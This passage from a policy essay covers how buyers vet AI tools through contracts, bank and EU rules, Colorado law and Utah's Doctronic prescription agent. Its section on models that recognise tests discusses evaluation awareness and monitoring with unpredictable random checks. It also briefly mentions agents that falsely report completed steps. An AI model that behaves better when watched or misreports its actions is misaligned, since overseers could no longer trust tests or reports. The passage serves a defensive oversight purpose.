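When a rejected applicant complains that a tool scored her lower because of her age, the buyer needs records of the data the tool received, the version that scored her, her score, the cut-off that day and what the recruiter did next. Without these records, the buyer cannot tell whether she is right or find other applicants with the same complaint. The contract should list the records, set how long the vendor keeps them and let the buyer download them without asking the vendor.

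For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of the recorded steps the system took, the sources it retrieved and the access that human reviewers had. The vendor has to supply only what the system records. The clause also warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A buyer might learn from the summary that an agent looked up an applicant's former employer, but not why it gave her a low score. Zava suggests retrieving one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing.

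Incident reports cover problems that the vendor discovers before the buyer does. The GSA clause requires a vendor to report a material change within seven days if it makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, and to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change. Suppose an update on 1 March starts marking down older applicants, and the vendor notices on 10 April and tells the employer on 17 April. An employer with 200 applications a day has 47 days of decisions to review, or about 9,400 applications. The vendor doesn't have to report problems it hasn't identified, so the contract should also require it to look for them, as M-25-22 encourages.

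The notice also covers only changes. In *Lowe*, Cerner had known for years of another hospital's complaint about delayed orders, but its software had not recently become worse. A buyer that wants to learn of long-standing faults should also require the vendor to report serious complaints from other customers.

### Time to test an update

GSA's clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. This lets the buyer see how well the new version works, which notice of an update alone would not show. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it.

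Fifteen days can be enough if the test cases are ready. Suppose an employer has 5,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and runs them all through both versions. The versions disagree on 200 applications. The old one was right about 130 of these and the new one about 70, so the new version makes 60 more mistakes, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The standard error is roughly

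√(130 + 70) ÷ 5,000

or 0.28 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the employer had tested each version on a different 5,000 applications, with an error rate of about 10%, the standard error would have been 0.6 points and the result would have been borderline. Running both versions on the same cases is what makes a short window useful, and it is possible only while the old version still works.

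The vendor may not control the timing. When another company withdraws the underlying model, the GSA clause requires the vendor only to pass on the news within five business days and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. A recruitment company that had built its product on that model would have needed part of those 61 days to adapt it, leaving its customers less time to test the result.

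M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that vendors restore the previous version if a new one fails. A vendor can't do this if the developer has switched off the model that the previous version runs on. Until the buyer finds a replacement, it then needs staff who can read applications without the tool.

### Thresholds and the right to leave

If a contract sets a performance threshold, the vendor breaches it when the tool falls short. The threshold has to specify a measure, the data, a period and the consequences of a failure. For example, an employer might require the tool to shortlist women at least 80% as often as men in each quarter. After one failure, the vendor would have 30 days to repair the tool, and the employer would pay nothing in the meantime. After a second, the employer could end the contract without a penalty.

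A small number of applicants can trigger such a term by chance. Suppose the tool gives men and women the same 30% chance of being shortlisted. With 100 applicants of each sex per quarter, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.80 in about one quarter in seven, compared with less than one in a thousand if there were 1,000 of each. A small employer should measure the ratio over a year, or treat a single failure as a reason to investigate.

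Both sides must also be able to tell whether the tool has met the standard. GSA's clause reserves the government's right to assess models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who does not know exactly what that phrase means and wants requirements contractors can understand. Her criticism is fair, since two examiners could test the same answers and disagree about whether the vendor had complied.

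The clause allows the government to suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. A private buyer needs a similar right, or it may have to choose between using a tool it distrusts and breaking the contract.

Leaving a vendor can be expensive. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, the clause caps what the vendor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, that is $500,000. If removing the system costs $800,000, the agency pays the other $300,000. M-25-22 requires terms that make it easier to change vendors, such as rights to move data and clear prices.

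When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything made from it, such as a model trained on it, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy but can destroy evidence. An employer that copies this term into its own contract should save its logs before the deletion, because an applicant might sue a year after the employer stops using the tool.

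### Indemnity clauses and their limits

An indemnity clause determines which company ultimately pays a claim. If a rejected applicant sues the employer, the employer tells the vendor, which takes over the defence or repays the employer's costs and damages. The applicant can still sue the employer, and the employer still has to pay if the vendor cannot.

Vendors usually limit their promise to cover a buyer's legal losses. Some cover only claims that the product infringes a copyright or patent, which would not help with a discrimination suit. Many exclude losses that arise after the buyer has changed the settings or used the product for another purpose. Vendors also commonly cap what they will pay at the amount the buyer paid them in the previous year. Under that cap, if an employer pays $200,000 a year and discrimination claims cost it $3 million, the vendor pays $200,000 and the employer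 pays $2.8 million.

The contract may also make the buyer indemnify the vendor. An employer that signs such a clause could have to pay for a fault it had no way to find. Federal agencies generally cannot give an open-ended indemnity, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not approved.

A buyer should ask for an indemnity that names discrimination claims, sets a cap in proportion to the number of applicants, and still applies if the buyer used the tool as the vendor instructed. It should also ask whether the vendor has insurance to cover the indemnity. The clause may still be unenforceable in some places. Under Colorado's new law, companies that develop or use screening tools cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

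### Why a bank validates a model it bought

Banks used statistical models to score borrowers long before today's AI systems. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervise banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it.

Its central idea was independent validation, meaning that the people who judge a model should not be the people who built it or who benefit from its use. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans should not be the one to approve software that speeds up lending. Validators also need enough expertise to find a model's weaknesses and enough authority to get it changed.

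Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether it keeps working as intended, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. SR 11-7 applied the same principles to models banks bought. A bank cannot assume that a vendor's results will hold for its own applicants, just as a hospital buying a sepsis tool cannot assume they will hold for its own patients.

SR 11-7 advised banks to rely more on tests of the outputs if the vendor kept its code secret. One test is to raise an applicant's income by 10%, change nothing else and check that the score does not fall. Another is to score the same applicants with a different model and examine where the scores differ. The guidance also advised banks to plan for when a vendor's model was no longer available.

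Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder for loans than for sepsis, because a bank doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a tool approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, the repayment rate is 95%, whether 20 or 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank can learn more by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, or by checking credit records to see whether the people it rejected repaid other lenders. An employer has the same problem, because it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

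### The looser guidance of 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but smaller banks are not exempt. The notice *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* applies the guidance to every institution the FDIC supervises.

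The bank guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads loan applications. The GSA clause for federal agencies has the opposite coverage. The excluded models are the kind whose behaviour is hardest to predict, though KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan a request for information on them.

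The penalty for ignoring the guidance is also weaker. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. KPMG explains that regulators will criticize a bank only when poor risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of law. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its screening tool can no longer object on that ground alone. If the tool has caused reckless lending, regulators can order the bank to stop and can fine it.

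Banks still have duties under the regulators' 2023 guidance on third parties. It is not among the four withdrawn documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), which include 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that hires an outside company remains as responsible for the activity as if it did the work itself. The bank should investigate the vendor before choosing it, negotiate suitable terms, monitor its performance and plan for the end of the relationship.

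The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal statute, also entitles a rejected borrower to the specific reasons for the rejection. A bank that cannot explain its vendor's score may be unable to give those reasons accurately. The bank therefore has a legal incentive to study the model, even though the guidance is not enforceable.

### The EU AI Act: information, use and rights

The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market, usually the vendor. The Act's strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness.

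Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions with:

- the system's intended purpose and its accuracy, including how the provider measured it;
- known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks;
- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- the human oversight it needs and how to collect its logs.

This resembles the rule in *Taylor* that a manufacturer must warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, but it covers accuracy as well as danger. It does not entitle the buyer to a test account or the training data. Providers of recruitment and credit tools may certify their own compliance, so the official mark on such a product does not mean an outsider has tested it.

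Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, tell applicants that the system is being used, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers' representatives before introducing such a system at work.

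Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test the tool before buying it. A careful deployer would probably test it anyway, since it could hardly know whether its data suited the system without trying it. But an employer that relied only on the instructions when buying might well comply with the article.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how an AI system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the authorities of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. It therefore applies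 to a private bank that screens borrowers but not to a private employer that screens job applicants.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. This fine does not apply to breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for a missing rights assessment depends on national law.

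None of these duties binds a buyer of a screening tool yet. They were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as screening tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products.

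Buyers should still prepare now for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market when those rules begin is generally covered only after a significant change to its design, so an employer that buys a tool in December 2026 may never receive Article 13 instructions unless its contract requires them.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This helps employers compare error rates between ethnic groups, which requires data on applicants' ethnicity that European data protection law restricts.

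### Colorado: from assessments to notices

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required more of private buyers than any other American state law. Employers and lenders that used a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by it. They had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's effects every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. They also had to tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from several of these duties.

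A deployer that followed the Act was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

No one ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI Act. Its start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The governor signed its replacement on 14 May. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the original was too prescriptive.

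Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs and loans. It focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms and the yearly assessment.

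The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then on what deployers have to disclose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the law.

Goodwin argues that the law may still lead companies to do the assessments it no longer requires, because it now covers more financial and health care organisations and prevents them from passing on responsibility for discrimination. That seems likely for a large lender whose lawyers follow such changes, but a small firm that has never suspected its software of bias may send out the notices without doing an assessment.

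### One purchase under the four sets of rules

The table sets out what each buyer of the screening tool would have to do, or in the bank's case what regulators advise.

| Buyer | Before use | During use | If the buyer does not check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Judge whether the use is high-impact; test competing products where practicable | Regular tests on data hidden from the vendor | It must stop or pause a high-impact use that misses the minimum practices | In force |
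| Large US bank | Investigate the vendor; have independent staff validate the model | Monitor scores and compare them with repayments | Criticism or a penalty only for unsafe practice or a breach of law | In force; model guidance excludes generative AI and agents |
| EU bank | Study the provider's instructions; assess effects on rights | Human oversight, monitoring, logs and reports of risks | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
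| EU private employer | Study the instructions; tell workers' representatives | The same as an EU bank | The same fine | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado employer or lender | Prepare notices for applicants | Keep records and offer human review | Responsibility for discrimination that it cannot shift by contract | Due on 1 January 2027 |

Suppose the tool marks down anyone who has been out of work for two years, which affects more women than men because more women leave work to raise children. A federal agency would discover this before signing if its test cases included employment gaps that long. A bank's validators could add a two-year gap to an application, leave everything else unchanged and see the score drop.

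An EU employer would first check the provider's instructions for the system's results for women. If the provider had not reported any, the employer might notice a problem only later, while monitoring its shortlists. In Colorado the employer has no duty to test for bias. A rejected woman would learn from a notice that software had influenced the decision, and could ask for a person to review it. But if only 20 of 5,000 rejected applicants ask for a review, the reviewers could correct all 20 decisions without noticing a pattern in the software's results.

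## Doctronic in Utah: vetting an AI agent that acts on its own

A recruiter can overrule a screening tool before an applicant is rejected, but an AI agent carries out its own decisions, so a mistake may reach a patient before any person has seen it. In January 2026 Utah began letting an agent made by the telehealth company Doctronic renew prescriptions. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, calls the programme the first in the country to authorise this.

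Doctronic uses its own product on patients, so no hospital had to decide whether to buy it. State officials vetted it, and a hospital that wanted a similar agent would face most of the same questions.

### What the state waived

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for a company while the company tests a product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not treat Doctronic's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice if the company kept to agreed limits.

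According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name so that a practitioner is accountable for it. But the division agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was being the named prescriber. Patients kept their right to sue, so they could still sue that doctor, though it is unclear what someone who never saw the case should have done differently.

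Utah requires companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. Doctronic describes its policy as the first of its kind. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI is responsible for mistakes the way a signing doctor normally is. Insurance provides money if a court holds the company liable, but does not make the company liable.

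Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A hospital in another state would still need permission from that state's regulators.

### How the agent renews a prescription

The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

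The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of about 190 drugs includes blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and two widely used blood thinners. The state later removed from the list flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

Some of these renewals are harder than they look. The right dose of the blood thinner apixaban depends partly on how well the kidneys work, and a patient may not notice that theirs are getting worse. The original agreement did not require the agent to see the patient's medical record, so it might have to rely on the patient's account of a kidney test. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reconsidered this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which discusses whether the trial should depend on access to the record. The State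 of Utah's slides for its medical board list improved requirements on records among later changes.

### What Doctronic had shown beforehand

Doctronic offered the state a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where the two differed.

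These results are weak evidence of how well the agent handles renewals. A patient with a sore throat describes a new problem, whereas the danger in a renewal is often a slow change the patient has not noticed. Both of Doctronic's founders also co-wrote the study. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful safeguards in the trial but criticised the limited evidence before launch. A hospital could have asked for a better test, in which the agent handles several thousand past renewal requests and doctors with the full records judge its decisions.

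### Three stages of review

The agreement relies on close supervision at the start to make up for the thin evidence. The table's last column gives the highest rate of dangerous renewals that would still be plausible if the doctors had found none.

| Stage | Cases | When a doctor checks | Rate still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the order | 1.2% |
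| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | After the order has gone out | 0.24% |
| 3 | Everyone later | Monthly, for 5% to 10% of renewals | Depends on the number checked |

The rates come from the formula

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the total number of cases checked so far. It assumes that doctors recognise every dangerous renewal they see.

The third stage would be slow to find a rare fault. If the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous, a random 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one. Over a year the chance rises to 92%, but by then 24 patients have received a dangerous renewal.

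The office has since tightened the first stage. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve each advance. Under the original rule, a good record on blood pressure pills could have released blood thinners from review as well.

### The first five months

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who thought the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. For every 100 requests, that gives roughly:

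| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| AI referred the case | 19 | 9 | 28 |

When a doctor did not accept a recommended renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor reviewed only renewals the first had not accepted, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

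The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient wrongly told the AI that a kidney test was normal, the doctor could rely on the same error and approve the renewal. According to TechTarget, the doctors who objected wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm what the AI had recorded. They worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

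The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave an earlier account of safety in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the trial. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious incidents. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. That evidence matters because running out of medicine is also dangerous, and all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas.

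### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the trial's suspension. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board learned of the programme from the news, according to its head, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch. Officials refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still checking every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it does not address the board's main worry about what would happen when doctors stopped checking every renewal. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

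### How it compares with supervising a surgeon

Harrison Medical Center let Dr Bildsten use its surgical robot alone after two supervised operations. Doctronic's requirement of 250 checked renewals for each drug group is a much larger number, but the two are hard to compare. Bildsten was already an experienced surgeon who only needed to learn one machine. A supervisor in the operating theatre can also see the patient and step in, while Doctronic's reviewers see the AI's notes.

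Harm from a bad renewal can also take longer to appear than harm from surgery. A surgeon's supervisor usually learns within hours that an operation has gone badly, but a patient who should have stopped a drug may take it for months before anything happens. A doctor who checks a renewal the same day can therefore tell whether it looked reasonable, but can't yet know if it was safe. The first stage should include a call to each patient, or a search of their records, some weeks after the renewal.

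A hospital that supervises a new surgeon is assessing the same person who will later work alone, but Doctronic may change its system between stages. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals were overcautious. Suppose the tuned system approves all nine of the overcautious referrals in the table, but also two of the 19 justified ones. Then 2% of all requests would become renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Review of the first 250 cases would not have detected this, because it tested the more cautious version. A hospital should return an agent to full review after any such change.

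### A licence for software

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania helped write the 2025 proposal to license AI after tests and a period of supervised practice. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect licensed a non-human to practise medicine. Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

The main practical objection is that no body exists to grant such a licence, so each hospital has to repeat the examination. Utah's office does some of this work, but its approval covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. The office also states that its agreements are not endorsements, so a hospital would be wrong to cite one as proof of a product's quality.

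The pass marks differ even within Utah's programme. TechRepublic reports that Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and reach 99% in the next 1,000. For newer agents that diagnose and treat, the office asks for at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops. Doctronic's original agreement lists how often the system matches doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91%, or even its 97%, would fall short of Legion's mark if the state counted matches the same way in both trials.

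A licensing body could set one standard and publish the results, which would save small hospitals a lot of work. A doctor's licence covers one person, but an AI licence might cover a model, a product or one version of a product, and the body would have to decide which. Licensing a version would mean re-examining the product after every update, while a licence for the product as a whole might soon cover something different from what the body examined. I think it would be better to license a version and allow small changes that pass a standard set of test cases.

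Some states may prefer that only humans prescribe. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles, asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" already exclude AI, and whether states will pass laws that require a live, licensed person.

In October, Utah approved three more health trials. Vaidya (2026) writes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Outside evaluators will vet new proposals. If the state publishes their findings, other hospitals could start from them.

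The American Medical Association released its own framework for AI agents the same month. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the framework's central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and four questions guide its approach to liability and licensure. Under that principle, a hospital could let an agent draft orders, then issue a few kinds, and add more only when the results justify it. But the association cannot grant or withdraw an agent's authority, so each hospital would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

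### Agents built on rented models

Many vendors rent the language model inside their agent from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and add their own instructions and connections to other software. The hospital may have no contract with the developer. Doctronic's agreement does not identify the model its system uses or require retesting when that model changes.

Developers replace their models every few months, sometimes sooner than a hospital can finish a trial. If a hospital needs four months to collect 250 cases in each drug group, and the vendor changes models every five months, the hospital has one month of normal use before it should start again. It could shorten the retest by running the new model on the earlier cases. That would catch changes in the agent's decisions but not in how it questions patients, because the patients' answers are already recorded.

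An agent can also fail in more ways than a tool that produces a score. It may choose the right drug and send the order to the wrong pharmacy, or send it twice. It may fail to look up a prescription and carry on as if it had. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

if each of k steps fails independently with probability e. A renewal with 12 steps that each work 99.5% of the time contains an error about 5.8% of the time. Many of these errors would be harmless, or a later step would catch them, but a test that looks only at the final decision would miss most of the rest.

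The hospital therefore needs to check what the agent did as well as what it concluded. For each test case, the hospital can compare the agent's account with the records of the other systems involved. If the agent reports that it checked for drug interactions, the interaction database should have a record of a matching query.

### Who controls the agent

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner in October that many health systems and the leading developers were in a "standoff" over who would control agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson took Doctronic's insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept a share of the liability that health systems now bear.

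The hospital and the developer can divide the powers that make up control of the agent. The hospital can decide which records the agent may open and which orders it may issue, and it can cut off the agent's access. Only the developer can change or withdraw the model. Both may want the logs, the hospital to investigate injuries and the developer to detect misuse. A hospital that is responsible for harm the agent causes should at least insist on the power to stop it immediately, without asking the vendor or the developer. The hospital should also be able to refuse a new model until it has finished testing, although the developer may soon retire the old one.

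### What outsiders can tell a buyer

A hospital cannot thoroughly examine a general-purpose model by itself, but others publish evidence about the main ones. The easiest evidence to find is the system card, a developer's report of its own tests on a new model.

The same model can behave differently in two products if their vendors give it different instructions, so a system card cannot replace a test of the vendor's agent. The card also covers only what the developer chose to test and publish.

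Outside examiners provide a partial check on this. METR, a non-profit, has tested several developers' models. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information. That information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Examiners who want to see more usually need a private contract with the developer, and the developer can then influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish.

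Even a frank report on a general-purpose model is mainly useful for choosing a developer. The hospital cannot learn from it whether an agent will notice that a patient on apixaban has failing kidneys.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of developers, with four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health care and defence. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so an audit report should state which version of the system it covers and when it stops being valid.

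The hospital's contract should also name the exact model. Otherwise the vendor could move its agent to a cheaper model that no outsider has examined.

### Models that recognise a test

There is reason to doubt that a model behaves the same way in tests as it will at work, and all of this evidence depends on that assumption. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested.

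A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better as a result, and a buyer who sees good results cannot tell whether it would have acted the same way otherwise. This uncertainty weakens any check that a hospital makes only before purchase, and it also affects published evaluations.

A hospital should test the agent on real past cases, with their gaps and spelling mistakes, because invented patients with tidy histories make a test easy to recognise. Better still, it can have the agent prepare real orders for current patients while a doctor decides whether to release them, as in Doctronic's first stage. The agent should receive the same instructions whether or not a doctor will check the order, so that it can't use them to tell which orders a doctor will check.

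The hospital should also keep some of these checks after the trial ends. If it holds back a random 2% of orders for a doctor to approve, the agent can never predict which orders will be checked. At 1,000 renewals a month, that is 20 orders, which one doctor could probably review in an afternoon. A sample this small would miss rare faults, but within a few months it would show whether the agent had become much less careful after the trial.

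Limits outside the model are more dependable. If the pharmacy's software rejects every AI order for a drug not on the approved list, the rule holds regardless of how the agent assesses its situation. The agent can still wrongly renew a drug on the list, so the choice of drugs matters a good deal. A hospital could reasonably let an agent renew an allergy tablet long before it let one renew a blood thinner.

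## How liability for negligent selection would change what buyers do

A hospital that tests an AI agent pays for the test, while most of the benefit goes to its patients. It has less reason to test if it never has to pay for the injuries that testing would have prevented. The Washington Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in how hospitals choose doctors in *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984).

Maria Pedroza was about eight months pregnant in December 1978 when she developed the classic signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that raises blood pressure. Her doctor, Ben Bryant, prescribed only bed rest and aspirin. She arrived at Skagit Valley Hospital in a coma. Surgeons delivered her baby, but she died. Her husband sued the hospital for granting Bryant privileges.

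The judges accepted that hospitals must take care to have competent doctors. They reasoned, as the Washington Supreme Court recalled in *Taylor*, that hospitals are well placed to monitor doctors and that liability would give hospitals "a financial incentive to insure the competency of their medical staffs".

Skagit Valley still won, because Bryant had treated Pedroza outside the hospital. The hospital had already required him to consult another doctor about severe cases of her condition, but that rule did not apply in his own office.

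Ward (1984), in *Corporate Negligence Actions Against Hospitals*, gives two reasons why hospitals can monitor doctors well. They can observe the work where it happens, and they have other doctors on staff who can judge it. A hospital that buys AI can also observe the tool in use, but it may employ nobody who can judge it. Even so, a Washington patient could argue that the doctrine of corporate negligence already covers such purchases, because the state's standard jury instructions, according to Perkins Coie, list the supply of equipment as one kind of corporate negligence.

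### Making a gatekeeper pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they did not commit but might have prevented. A gatekeeper can prevent harm by withholding cooperation. An accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, and a hospital can refuse to buy a dangerous product. Unlike Kraakman's typical gatekeeper, the hospital also benefits directly from the product, so asking it to pay for some of the harm is fairer.

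*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), an economist's survey of the field, gives two main reasons for making one party pay for another's fault. One is that the party made to pay may know more about the danger and be able to reduce it. A hospital, for example, knows which patients it treats and how busy its nurses are. The other is that the party at fault may be unable to pay. A start-up with $500,000 has little more to lose from a $4 million injury than from a $500,000 one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A hospital with more money at stake can insist on better testing.

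Liability for negligent selection is not worth imposing on everyone who deals with a wrongdoer. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner whose delivery driver causes an accident. Making the homeowner pay would add legal costs and do little for safety, because the homeowner has little influence over how the driver drives. A clinic that uses an AI scheduling assistant on the vendor's standard terms may be in a similar position, while a hospital that chooses a triage tool and sets its thresholds has much more influence.

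### When a check pays for itself

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad tool would do $4 million of harm to patients over the life of the contract, so the expected harm is $400,000. A $150,000 check catches 70% of bad tools, which the hospital then refuses to buy. A longer check costs $300,000 and catches 80%.

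| Check | Cost of the check | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Standard | $150,000 | $120,000 | $270,000 |
| Longer | $300,000 | $80,000 | $380,000 |

The standard check costs $150,000 and prevents $280,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. The longer check costs another $150,000 but prevents only another $40,000 of expected harm. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses a similar table to show that the best level of care is often not the highest.

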